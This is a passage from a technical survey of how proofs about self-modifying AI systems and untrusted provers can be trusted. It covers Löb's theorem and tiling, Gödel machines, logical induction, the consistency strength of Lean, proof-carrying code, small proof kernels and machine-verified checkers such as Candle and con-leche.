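Fallenstein found a better sequence, which never ends and in which each theory proves the next one sound, but only for claims of a restricted form. These claims say that a condition a program can test holds at every time t. For example, the claim that at every time t the AI has not destroyed the world has this form if the world is computable. Most safety claims have this form, so the restriction is less serious than it may seem. Fallenstein and Soares still consider the result a partial solution, and *Vingean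 Reflection*, a list of open problems from a MIRI workshop, calls the existing solutions "by no means satisfactory" although they handle the standard examples.

Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built a working version of the idea in 2015, in the proof assistant HOL4. For a given statement, their tool produces a theorem that if the statement is provable in HOL4's logic, then it is true. HOL4's kernel checks a proof of each such theorem, so the kernel needs no new rules. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, because the theorems depend on an assumption about large infinite sets that HOL4's logic can't prove. With a hierarchy of such assumptions, the method extends to systems that replace themselves.

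*HOL in HOL* (2026) shows how much extra strength this takes by proving, in Isabelle, the consistency of a copy of higher-order logic, the family of theories that HOL4 and Isabelle use. If the copy lacks the axiom that there are infinitely many objects, Isabelle's ordinary logic is enough, because a model containing a single object suffices. For the full copy, the proof needs a further axiom that supplies a large universe of sets.

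### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a self-improving system based on proofs a decade before the work on tiling. The machine starts with a program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what is known of the environment, and the rewards. One of the paper's sample axioms makes the total reward rise by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1.

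The search program looks for new code together with a proof of a *target theorem*, the theorem that switching to the new code now yields higher expected reward than leaving the machine as it is. When it finds both, the machine runs the new code, which may overwrite anything, including the search program. Leaving the machine as it is includes continuing to search, so the proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worth it. Schmidhuber can therefore prove that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the original search procedure, and not just better than the current code.

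Schmidhuber accepts that, even with unlimited computing power, the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. He gives pathological environments as examples and remarks that where no proof exists, humans can't do much either.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine has trouble justifying ordinary rewrites of its own code. If the new code is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the old machine can't prove those axioms consistent, so it can't prove that the new machine will choose well. It also can't prove that switching is strictly better than waiting, because it can't rule out that its own axioms are inconsistent. If they were, it might later "prove" any policy optimal, and the policy it happened to adopt might really be the best one.

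This argument rules out one natural way to prove the target theorem, but it doesn't show that no useful rewrite has a proof. It does weaken Schmidhuber's remark about humans, because a person who has used ZFC for years without meeting a contradiction can decide to rely on its consistency, while a machine that acts only on proofs from fixed axioms cannot.

### Trust by degrees

That kind of reliance rests on experience, and one can try to formalize it with probabilities. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as a theorem prover proves new results. The probabilities behave like prices in a betting market, and they must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

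A logical inductor that receives theorems of Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove PA consistent, but it comes to assign high probability to the claim that nobody will find a contradiction. On day n, it assigns some probability to the statement that no proof of up to 2ⁿ symbols derives a contradiction from PA. If PA is consistent, this probability approaches 1 as n grows, even though by day 100 the statement covers proofs of up to about 10³⁰ symbols, far more than anyone could search. The same holds if 2ⁿ is replaced by any other computable function, or if the same inductor assigns probabilities to such statements about ZFC, a much stronger theory than PA.

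The theorem doesn't specify when the probability will become high. It also covers only proofs up to a growing length, and *Logical Induction* itself raises the objection that this is a claim about computations that search for contradictions, not about the axioms. For the full sentence Con(PA), which puts no limit on proof length, the inductor's probability converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because only provable statements get a probability that tends to 1.

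An inductor can also defer to its own future probabilities, but only roughly. Exact deference fails for the sentence "tomorrow's probability for this sentence will be below 50%". If the inductor learned today that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 60%, it should conclude that the sentence is false and assign it 0, not 60%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) preserves self-trust by giving the present inductor only limited precision about its future probabilities.

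Probabilistic reasoning seems a promising way past the Löbian obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. Earlier results, according to *Embedded Agency* (2019), covered only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as accepting any outcome above a threshold. But Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system designed to escape the obstacle ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

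If a self-checking system assigns a probability of 0.999 to a theory's consistency, that number can't serve as a certificate, because nobody else can check it without trusting the process that produced it. The known algorithm for logical induction is also far too slow to run on any problem of interest.

### Two dissents

Sergei Artemov disputes the usual interpretation of Gödel's theorem. "PA is consistent" means that no derivation in PA ends in 0 = 1. Artemov reads this as an endless series of statements, one for each derivation: derivation 0 doesn't end in 0 = 1, derivation 1 doesn't, and so on. Con(PA) replaces the series with a single sentence that begins "for all x". In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), Artemov argues that this sentence is a stronger claim than the series. Some models of PA's axioms contain "nonstandard" numbers besides 0, 1,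 2 and so on, and "for all x" covers those too, although no real derivation has a nonstandard number as its code.

Artemov then offers a proof of the series inside PA. This *selector proof*, as he calls it, has two parts: a procedure that produces a PA-proof of each statement in the series, and a proof in PA that the procedure always works. Mathematicians use this form routinely, as Artemov (2024) points out in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*. For example, a textbook proof that X implies not-not-X for every formula X is a procedure for proving each case.

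His procedure relies on the fact that any derivation D uses only finitely many of PA's infinitely many axioms, so those it uses are all among the first n for some n. Logicians have long known that, for each n, PA proves that its first n axioms are consistent. The procedure reads D, finds n, and uses the proof for that n to conclude that D doesn't end in 0 = 1. PA can prove that this works for every D.

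The mathematics is correct, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule it out. Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that, for every derivation D in PA, *PA proves* that D doesn't end in 0 = 1. Concluding from this that no D ends in 0 = 1 requires the further assumption that what PA proves about each D is true.

A much cruder procedure also satisfies Artemov's definition. It reads the last line of D. If D isn't a proof of 0 = 1, the procedure writes out that check as a PA-proof. If D *is* a proof of 0 = 1, it adds a few lines to D to get a PA-proof that D isn't a proof of 0 = 1, since a contradiction implies anything. PA can also verify that this procedure always works, and an inconsistent theory could do the same for itself. Artemov's own procedure doesn't use this trick, but because his definition allows it, a selector proof by itself gives a doubter little reason to believe that a theory is consistent. The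 survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) credits Artemov with vindicating David Hilbert's programme of consistency proofs "to some extent", and then expresses consistency as a single sentence.

Dan Willard instead weakened the theory. Gödel's theorem assumes a certain amount of arithmetic, and Willard spent decades looking for theories that have slightly less than that and can prove their own consistency. The theories in the papers he lists in *About the Chasm Separating the Goals of Hilbert's Consistency Program* (2018) prove that any two numbers have a sum, but not that any two numbers have a product.

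Multiplication matters because it makes numbers grow fast. Doubling 2 ten times gives 2,048, while squaring it ten times gives a number with 309 digits. Code numbers for formulas and proofs get very large, and a theory that can't prove that large enough numbers exist can't carry out Gödel's argument about itself.

Willard's *On the Significance of Self-Justifying Axiom Systems* (2013) describes the theories as having a "fragmentary knowledge of their consistency", under definitions of consistency that are diluted but still have content. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011) says Gödel's theorem sharply limits how strong such systems can become. A theory that can't assume that two numbers always have a product is also poorly suited to verifying a compiler or proving the Riemann hypothesis.

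### What a Lean proof takes for granted

In practice, people pick a strong theory and assume it is consistent. Lean's theory is a version of the *calculus of inductive constructions*, in which every object has a type. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reassures mathematicians used to set theory by citing a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ZFC into the calculus, and a version of the calculus back into ZFC plus a hierarchy of *inaccessible cardinals*.

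An inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size so large that the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones never reach it. The sets below it satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so if one exists, ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it can't prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists either.

Mario Carneiro's 2019 thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, showed that the theory of Lean 3, the version then in use, is consistent exactly if ZFC remains consistent when we add, for every whole number n, the axiom that there are at least n inaccessible cardinals. These cardinals correspond roughly to Lean's *universes*, a sequence of types in which each universe is a member of the next. The sequence resembles the chain from T₀ to T₃, because higher universes allow proofs that the theory of lower ones is consistent. For instance, Lean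 can prove that ZFC is consistent, but that proof gives no reassurance to someone who doubts ZFC, because it depends on a stronger theory.

A single proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many inaccessible cardinals, not the whole ladder. If the theorem, like the earlier one about the sandbox, is that every case passes a test a program can run, the theory only has to be consistent for the theorem to be true. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this form, so accepting Claude's proof only requires believing that assuming inaccessible cardinals leads to no contradiction, not that they exist.

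Nobody can remove this last assumption by proof. Kang and Kim note that a stronger theory can prove T consistent, but the stronger theory's consistency needs a proof in a still stronger one, and so on without end. They still see an advantage, because every safety proof in T depends on the same assumption, which logicians have been trying to refute for about a century.

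## How small checkers have been made

People have to assume that a theory is consistent, but the program that checks its proofs is ordinary software. Since the 1970s, engineers have been finding out how short that program can be. Some of the most careful measurements come from operating systems rather than mathematics.

### Programs that arrive with a proof

An operating system sometimes runs a stranger's code in its most privileged part, where a stray write to memory can corrupt everything else. Packet filters are one example. A packet filter is a short routine that looks at each packet arriving from the network and decides whether an application wants it. The system could test every step of the routine as it runs, but that is slow. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed *proof-carrying code*, which moves all the testing to the moment when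 the program arrives:

1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains a *precondition*, which describes what the program can rely on when it starts, a list of axioms and proof rules, and a procedure called a *verification-condition generator*.
2. The producer runs the generator on the finished machine code and gets a formula. If the formula holds, the program can't break the policy.
3. The producer proves the formula and sends the code and the proof together.
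4. The receiver runs the generator on the code it received and checks that the proof really proves the resulting formula.
5. If the check succeeds, the receiver runs the code as often as it likes, with no further tests.

The receiver repeats the generator's work because a dishonest producer could otherwise attach a valid proof of some harmless formula. Tampering with the code in transit normally changes the formula, so the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe.

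In one of Necula and Lee's examples, an operating system keeps a table in which each entry has two words of memory, a tag and a data word. A user's program may read both words, but it may write to the data word only if the tag isn't zero. The program loads both words and adds 1 to its copy of the data. If the tag is zero, it jumps to the end. Otherwise, it stores the new value.

The generator works through this program from the last instruction to the first. The final return requires nothing. The store requires the data word to be writable. Because of the jump, the store happens only when the tag isn't zero, so the requirement weakens to "if the tag isn't zero, the data word is writable". The two loads add the requirement that both words be readable. The precondition already includes all of this, so the proof is short, and the checker accepted it in 1.4 milliseconds. Without the jump, the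 formula would require the data word to be writable whatever the tag is. That doesn't follow from the precondition, so the producer would have no proof to send.

Necula and Lee then wrote four packet filters by hand for a workstation with a 175 MHz processor.

| The filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof together | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All packets of the internet protocol (IP) | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 ms |
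| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 ms |
| IP and address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 ms |
| Packets for one port, under the protocol TCP | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 ms |

The typical proof was about three times the size of the code. The standard method of the time, which interpreted each filter and tested it as it ran, took about ten times as long per packet as the proved code. Compared with that method, the port filter made up the time spent checking its proof after 1,200 packets, or about a second of the traffic recorded on a busy network. Compared with the closest competitor, which inserts memory tests into the machine code, it took 28,000 packets, or about half a minute.

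A simple theorem prover found the proofs in 5 to 10 seconds each. When it got stuck, the programmer had to supply a fact about arithmetic, such as that a number greater than 0 is at least 0. None of the four filters contains a loop. A program with loops needs an invariant for each one, like "the position is even" for the warehouse robot. *Proof-Carrying Code* leaves the work of finding invariants to the producer. The producer can use any tool, which can now be a language model, because the receiver doesn't have to trust it.

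### Removing the generator

The proof checker in this system took about five pages of C. The generator was harder to keep small. Its rules for a few kinds of instruction fit in a small figure, but a later version from Cedilla Systems was 23,000 lines of C, according to *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (Appel, 2001). It had to interpret each machine instruction, work out its effect on the formula, and read the declared parameters and results of every function.

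All 23,000 lines were in the trusted core, because the generator determines what the producer has to prove. If it overlooked one kind of store instruction, the formula would leave out those writes. The producer could then honestly prove the formula, and the checker would correctly accept the proof, even though the program overwrites protected memory.

Appel removed the generator by describing the processor itself in logic. The state of the machine consists of its registers r and its memory m, and each instruction is a relation between the state before and the state after, r′ and m′. Ignoring the move to the next instruction, "add registers j and k and put the result in register i" means:

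r′(i) = r(j) + r(k), r′(x) = r(x) for every other x, and m′ = m.

The definition of a load instruction also requires the address to be readable under the policy. If a program tries to load from a forbidden address, the real processor would carry on, but the definition gives no next state. A program is *safe* if, wherever it sits in memory, it never reaches a state that has no next state. This is a statement about the numbers that make up the machine code, and the producer has to prove it from the axioms of logic and arithmetic. The rules that the generator formerly applied become lemmas for the producer to prove, so a mistake in one of them makes a proof fail instead of letting a bad program through.

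Appel, Michael and colleagues built the smallest useful checker they could for this design, on the Sparc processor, and counted everything a user had to trust (*A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, 2003).

| Trusted part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Checker: reading formulas | 428 |
| Checker: storing proofs and checking them | 278 |
| Checker: input, output, errors and main program | 97 |
| Axioms and symbols of logic | 135 |
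| Axioms and symbols of arithmetic | 160 |
| Sparc: which number stands for which instruction | 460 |
| Sparc: what each instruction does | 1,005 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| **Total** | **2,668** |

Of the 2,668 trusted lines, 803 are the checker itself, written in C, and the other 1,865 are definitions and axioms. More than half of the trusted lines describe the Sparc processor. Anyone can write a second checker to test the first, but that tests only the C code, which is less than a third of the trusted lines. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent version of the definitions and axioms.

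They reached this total by accepting extra lines in one part of the core when those lines saved more reading elsewhere. Supplying the definitions as ready-made data would have removed the parser, the longest part of the checker, but a person would then have had to read 22,270 numbered nodes instead of 1,865 lines of formulas. They added 55 lines to the checker for simple arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, which replaced millions of lines of axioms such as "456 + 25 = 481". They also wrote out type information that a tool would normally fill in, which added 124 lines to the definitions but kept about 5,000 lines of the tool out of the core.

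The checker uses no library code apart from two calls to the operating system, one to read the proof and one to exit. It needs a C compiler, which could itself be faulty or malicious. The compiled checker has about 3,900 machine instructions, which Appel and colleagues considered few enough for a determined person to read and compare with the C source.

For comparison, they cite counts of 50,000 to 200,000 trusted lines for systems that run Java programs, and 36,000 for an earlier system based on proof-carrying code. They also mention that early web browsers with Java averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, 36,000 lines would contain about twelve bugs, and 2,668 lines would contain about one. The estimate is crude, because nobody knows whether logical definitions contain errors as often as browser code does.

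The smaller core makes more work for the producer. A sample proof of lemmas about Sparc programs ran to 287,285 lines and took the checker about ten seconds on a 1 GHz computer, while proofs for the packet filters had taken a few milliseconds to check on a much slower one. Later, 366 more lines of C let the receiver check such lemmas once and then reuse them as rules for many programs. Connecting a real compiler to the system took until 2005, six years after the project began, according to Princeton University's retrospective, *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*.

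Necula also tried to shrink the generator. In *A Sound Framework for Untrusted Verification-Condition Generators* (2003), he and Schneck let the producer supply most of the verifier, so the receiver trusts only a small part of it. Most working tools took neither route. In *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*, Gladshtein and Leino name Boogie, Why3 and Viper as successful tools that still generate verification conditions and whose verdicts are only as reliable as the generator.

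Some current work with language models keeps Appel's division of labour. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) has models write proofs about the machine code that users run for cryptographic routines. HOL Light checks the proofs, but the formal description of the processor must still be trusted.

### Theorems as protected values

People building proof assistants for mathematics faced a similar question earlier, because the programs' search procedures were already too long and changed too often to be trusted. They developed two designs, which differ in whether the system keeps the proof.

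Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, traces the LCF architecture to a shortage of memory. In 1972, Robin Milner's proof assistant at Stanford, called LCF, ran on a machine that dozens of researchers shared and that could address little more than one megabyte. Complete proofs quickly filled the memory. For the next version, in Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep only the theorems and discard the proof steps. The system then needed another way to guarantee that every stored theorem had a proof.

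His solution uses an *abstract data type*, a kind of value that the rest of the program can hold and pass around but can't construct directly. Here is a complete kernel in this style for a logic with nothing but "if ... then", in the programming language OCaml:

```
type formula = Atom of string | Imp of formula * formula

module Kernel : sig
  type thm
  val assume       : formula -> thm
  val discharge    : formula -> thm -> thm
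  val modus_ponens : thm -> thm -> thm
end = struct
  type thm = Thm of formula list * formula
  let assume a = Thm ([a], a)
  let discharge a (Thm (hyps, b)) =
    Thm (List.filter (fun h -> h <> a) hyps, Imp (a, b))
  let modus_ponens t1 t2 =
    match t1, t2 with
    | Thm (h1, Imp (a, b)), Thm (h2, c) when a = c ->
        Thm (h1 @ h2, b)
    | _ -> failwith "rule does not apply"
end
```

A theorem, of type `thm`, consists of a list of assumptions and a conclusion. The part between `sig` and the first `end` lists what the rest of the program can see, which is that theorems exist and that three functions produce them. `assume` takes a formula A and returns "A, assuming A". `discharge` turns "B, assuming A" into "if A then B". `modus_ponens` takes "if A then B" and A and returns B. It stops with an error if the two theorems don't have these forms.

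To prove "if p then p", a user writes `Kernel.discharge p (Kernel.assume p)`. The compiler rejects any attempt to write a theorem directly, such as `Thm ([], p)`, because the constructor `Thm` isn't visible outside the module. A person or a model can add a million lines of search code around this kernel, and every theorem will still come from the three rules. HOL Light, HOL4 and Isabelle all work this way. *Formalising Mathematics In Simple Type Theory* (2018) points out that HOL Light's users can type any OCaml code they like, and even incorrect code can't make the system generate a false theorem.

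The protection comes from OCaml, so OCaml's compiler belongs in the trusted core. Peano Lab's checker is written in Python, which gives no such protection. A Python program can define a new kind of object and what it means for that object to equal another. A forged object could be defined to equal any formula, and a test like `a = c` would then succeed when it shouldn't. The checker therefore accepts only objects of exactly the kinds its own kernel defines.

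### Proofs that travel

The other design keeps the proof as a data object, a *proof term*, which any other program can check again. In Lean, a proof term for "if p then p" is

```
fun h : p => h
```

Some small checkers treat statements as types and proofs as values of those types. A proof that p implies p, for example, is a function that takes a proof of p and returns it unchanged. The checker works out what the function proves and compares that with the statement, much as a compiler checks that a function returns a number. Necula and Lee's checker and Appel's both have to work this way because the receiver needs an object that it can check for itself.

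The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, who began the proof-checking project Automath in the 1960s, wanted the checking program to be short enough for a person to check by hand. A proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small independent program can recheck its proofs. A sceptic can then write their own checker and trust only that and the theory. Paulson concedes that the sceptic has to trust the kernel in Milner's design, because the system produces no certificate to recheck.

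Outsiders have taken up this invitation. In late November 2026, the public test site Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries that recheck Lean's stored proofs, including programs in Rust, Haskell, COBOL, Fortran and x86 assembly. One of the tests is Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose stored proofs take up 5.9 gigabytes. Lean's official kernel takes 33.7 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, the fastest entry takes 63 seconds, and *Lean4Lean* (2024), a checker written in Lean itself, takes 40.3 minutes.

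A checker that is given a stored proof term still has to work out much of the proof itself. In Lean, the whole proof that 100 × 100 = 10,000 can be `rfl`, which means "both sides are the same". This term leaves out the steps of the multiplication, so the checker has to do the multiplication to see that the term is right. For this reason, Mathematics and Computation's *What is a formal proof?* argues that proof terms in systems like Rocq are instructions for rebuilding a proof, with large parts of the proof missing. According to the post, storing the missing steps would add little confidence, because carrying out a step is exactly as complicated as checking that someone else carried it out.

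A commenter on the post, Günter Rote, answered with the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. Its recorded elementary steps compress to about 100 megabytes, and replaying them is reportedly much faster than running the original proof scripts. Another commenter, Matt Oliveri, explained that the scripts search for many of the steps, while the recording contains only the steps that worked.

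The designs also differ in whether the receiver has to run the sender's code. An LCF-style proof is a program, so rechecking it means executing it. The abstract type stops that program from forging a theorem, but not from deleting files. A proof term is only data, which is a practical advantage when proofs come from an untrusted model, although running LCF-style proofs in a sandbox gives similar protection.

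### Counting the lines of a kernel

*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* compares 17 proof assistants, ten of which have a small proof kernel. Published kernel sizes exist for only some of the best-known systems, and these figures don't all count the same things.

*Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) gives 430 lines for the core of HOL Light, slightly more than the 400 in *Developments in Formal Proofs*. The figures for Lean come from a forum discussion, *Trusted codebase size*, in which Dvořák (2025) asked how large Lean's core was. Floris van Doorn, who cautioned that he was not a great authority on the subject, guessed about 20,000 lines for the kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for the external checkers.

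According to Metamath Zero's own description, its proofs spell out everything, and separate tools handle the scripts that people write. *Metamath Zero* (Carneiro, 2019) reports that the verifier checks a large library of set theory proofs in under 200 milliseconds. That isn't comparable with Lean's 33.7 minutes, since the libraries differ in content and size, but it shows how little work remains when the proof leaves nothing for the checker to reconstruct.

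| System | Lines in the kernel | What the figure covers or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 400 to 430 | Covers types, terms and inference rules. Leaves out the OCaml compiler and the code that reads and prints formulas |
| Metamath Zero | No agreed count | The published measure is checking time, which leaves out the effort of reading the verifier |
| Isabelle | No agreed count | The kernel leaves out recursive functions and data types, which Isabelle derives |
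| Rocq | No agreed count | The kernel includes recursive functions and pattern matching |
| Lean, official | About 20,000 | A guess, because the kernel has no sharp boundary. Leaves out the C++ compiler |
| Lean, external checkers | 6,000 to 8,000 | Includes code for printing formulas, which a minimal checker could drop |

The size of even a single program depends on which files count as part of it. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* looked at a Lean checker written in Rust and found just over 1,000 lines in its central file, but more than 5,000 when the files it imports are included. Someone calling the checker "small" could be citing either number.

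Appel and colleagues estimate how hard a program is for a person to understand by counting its lines, excluding blank lines and comments, a measure they call crude but better than nothing. Programs of this kind tend to be about half as long in ML, the language family that includes OCaml, as in C. The programmer's aims affect length more than the language does. Appel and colleagues list three earlier checkers, all written in versions of ML for nearly identical logics in the HOL family. The central part takes 530 lines in one, 750 in another and 5,715 in the third, whose author wanted it to be fast.

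A line count estimates how long a checker would take to inspect, but it doesn't show whether anyone has inspected it or how hard the individual lines are. HOL Light declares its types, terms and theorems in seven lines, according to *Developments in Formal Proofs*, but a small mistake in the kernel could still make the whole system inconsistent. A very short checker could also implement an unsound theory, such as one whose only axiom is 0 = 1.

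### What belongs in a kernel

Lean's kernel is about fifty times as long as HOL Light's. Much of the difference comes from a disagreement about how much mathematics to build into a kernel. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, written after someone exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, Paulson (2026) argues for building in very little.

The dispute is mainly about *inductive types* and recursive functions. An inductive type is a collection built from a starting point by fixed rules. For example, a list is either empty or an item followed by a shorter list. Lean and Rocq build such types into the kernel. When a user declares a new type, the kernel checks that the declaration is legitimate and provides a rule for proofs by induction over it. This code is intricate, and if it accepts a bad declaration, that can lead to a contradiction.

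HOL Light and Isabelle derive inductive definitions from simpler principles. For example, the rules for even numbers are that 0 is even and that n + 2 is even whenever n is. A set of numbers is closed under these rules if it contains 0 and contains n + 2 whenever it contains n. Many sets are closed, including the set of all numbers. The even numbers are defined as the numbers that belong to every closed set.

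The induction rule is now an ordinary theorem. Suppose a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 2 whenever it holds for n. The numbers with the property then form a closed set, which must contain every even number. The kernel needs rules for sets but not for induction over even numbers. A program can carry out this construction for any inductive definition a user writes, and if the program has a bug, the kernel rejects its output.

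Recursive functions take more effort. The system has to show that each call leads only to calls on smaller arguments, then prove that a function with the required behaviour exists. Paulson says he can see why developers avoid this work, but he quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that postulating what one wants has the advantages of "theft over honest toil". In the 1980s Paulson derived a general form of recursion inside a type theory that seemed to lack it. Years later he found a paper that cited him for extending the theory with recursion, apparently on the assumption that it could not be derived.

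Paulson isn't sure why richer type theories don't derive these things as well, but suspects a technical reason. One reason is that their types can contain calculations. In Lean, "list of length 2 + 3" and "list of length 5" can both be types, and a function that expects a list of the second type should accept one of the first. The kernel can only treat them as the same type if it can calculate 2 + 3. If users had only a definition of addition and theorems about it, they would repeatedly have to convert between the two types by hand. Building recursion into the kernel makes the conversion automatic.

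Speed is another reason. A kernel that can run functions checks 100 × 100 = 10,000 by multiplying, while one that can't needs a chain of inferences. Paulson points out that systems with small kernels can still calculate, using derived rules for binary numbers, but long calculations take longer. Appel and colleagues wanted the smallest checker possible, yet still built in arithmetic because the alternative was much longer. HOL Light's kernel has equality as its only logical symbol and defines even "if ... then" and "for all" in terms of it. *A Qualitative Analysis of Kernel Extension for Higher Order Proof Checking* (2024) explores a middle course by adding more symbols and their rules to this kernel, which makes proofs smaller.

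Paulson also blames proof terms for large kernels, since the systems that store them are the ones that "seemingly need to put everything into the kernel". The cases in this section don't support that. Appel's checker stores complete proofs, but it does the actual checking in 278 lines and leaves even "and" and "or" to be defined from "for all" and "if ... then". A kernel becomes large when, under its theory, the checker has to calculate to tell whether two types are the same.

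Paulson recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to users who care most about soundness. He ranks Isabelle, which he created, behind them because it has had more bugs, though far fewer than some other systems. All three derive recursion and inductive types instead of building them into the kernel, so this design choice alone can't explain why some checkers are more reliable than others.

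## Checkers that have been proved correct

Even a short checker can contain a mistake that every reader misses. A proof that the checker never accepts a false statement would rule out such mistakes.

The OCaml kernel with the functions `assume`, `discharge` and `modus_ponens` is small enough to prove correct by hand. Call a theorem *valid* if its conclusion is true whenever all its assumptions are true. The invariant is that every theorem the kernel produces is valid:

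1. `assume` returns "A, assuming A", which is valid whatever A is.
2. `discharge` turns "B, assuming A and some other statements" into "if A then B, assuming the others". Suppose the others are true. If A is false, "if A then B" is true. If A is true, all the original assumptions hold, so B is true.
3. `modus_ponens` keeps the assumptions of both theorems. If they all hold, "if A then B" and A are both true, so B is true.

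No other function produces theorems. An atom p might be false, so the kernel can never produce p with no assumptions. A bug would have shown up in this argument. For example, if `discharge` dropped every assumption, it could turn "p, assuming p" into "if q then p" with no assumptions. That is false when q is true and p is false, so step 2 would fail.

Since 2006, researchers have produced correctness proofs for real kernels. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a proof that a checker accepts only true statements must use stronger assumptions than the theory the checker implements.

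### From source code to machine code

John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, described the first of these proofs in *Towards Self-Verification of HOL Light* (2006). He rewrote the core of the kernel as functions in HOL Light's own logic and proved that every theorem they derive is true in a set-theoretic model. The rewritten version left out the rules for introducing definitions and some unsafe behavior of the real program. For instance, OCaml at the time let a program change the letters of a stored string, so a user could rename a symbol inside a finished theorem.

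HOL Light itself checked the proof that its kernel is correct. A bug in the kernel could have made it accept an invalid proof, but an honest author would have had to trigger that bug by accident.

Milawa, a proof assistant by Jared Davis, starts as a checker written in about 2,000 lines of Lisp that accepts only elementary steps. A user can give it a faster checker that accepts larger steps, along with an elementary proof that whatever the new checker accepts also has an elementary proof. Milawa checks that proof and switches to the new checker. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Milawa only has to establish that an elementary proof exists, not that its conclusion is true.

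Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved in HOL4 that Milawa's logic is sound, that its Lisp code follows the logic, and that the machine code of a particular Lisp system runs Lisp correctly. Their 2015 paper combines these results into one theorem, that Milawa prints only true statements when it runs on that Lisp system.

Candle (2022), a copy of HOL Light, has a similar theorem. It is written in CakeML, a dialect of ML whose compiler has a machine-checked proof that the compiled code behaves like the source. Users can type any program into Candle while it runs, including one designed to forge a theorem. Candle's proof shows that every such program can obtain theorems only through the kernel's functions. HOL Light relies on OCaml's compiler for that protection.

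MetaRocq's developers, led by Matthieu Sozeau, proved in Rocq that any proof their checker accepts follows Rocq's written rules. They assumed, but did not prove, that every calculation the rules allow ends. This implies that the rules are consistent, which Rocq can't prove without additional assumptions. In 2020 they reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Rocq's kernel, mostly in the code rather than the theory, so a proof about the code addresses the more common problem.

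| Checker | Extra assumption | Lowest level the proof reaches | What remains trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | A very large set exists | An idealized copy of the source code | The rules for definitions, OCaml |
| Milawa | None beyond HOL4's logic | x86 machine code | HOL4, the formal description of the processor, the operating system |
| Candle | A suitable universe of sets exists | x86 machine code | HOL4, the formal description of the processor, the operating system |
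| MetaRocq | Every calculation ends | Functions in Rocq, which a tool converts to OCaml | The conversion, OCaml, the test that recursive functions terminate |

### A proof that follows Lean's own kernel

Mario Carneiro's lean4lean has two parts, a working checker and an unfinished proof about it. The checker closely follows the official C++ kernel that everyone uses, so the proof will also be informative about that kernel's design. Until the proof is complete, the checker can have the same bugs as the official kernel. In July 2026 the two shared a soundness bug, because Carneiro had ported the code for inductive types from the official kernel. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) notes that the consistency proof didn't yet cover inductive types, and that completing this part would have exposed the bug.

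By October the Lean developers expected Carneiro to finish within a few months. In early December, *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reported a rumour that AI had completed the missing theory, but nobody had published the work. Lean4lean also rejects seven of the 150 valid proofs in Lean Kernel Arena's tests. These rejections are inconvenient but can't make a false theorem pass.

### Con-leche

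Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organization that develops Lean. After people found several soundness bugs in Lean checkers in the summer of 2026, he didn't want to wait for lean4lean. Under his close supervision, Claude wrote a new kernel in Lean, *con-leche*, and a proof that it is consistent. The official Lean kernel accepted the proof, and in October con-leche became part of Lean's standard distribution.

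*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) states the theorem that every *environment* con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. An environment is the full list of definitions, axioms and theorems in a development. A model assigns a set to each type and a member of that set to each object of the type. For example, the type of natural numbers becomes the set {0, 1, 2, ...}, and the type of functions from numbers to numbers becomes the set of all such functions.

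Lean treats a statement as a type whose members are its proofs. In Carneiro's model, which con-leche's proof follows, a true statement becomes a set with one member, and a false statement, such as Lean's `False`, becomes the empty set. Con-leche can't accept an environment that contains a proof of `False`, because the model would have to assign that proof a member of the empty set, which has none.

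The model also has to interpret Lean's universes, so the proof needs inaccessible cardinals. In a forum discussion, Rute (2024) describes each universe as roughly a Grothendieck universe, the kind of set that an inaccessible cardinal provides, and adds that Mathlib uses only about four levels.

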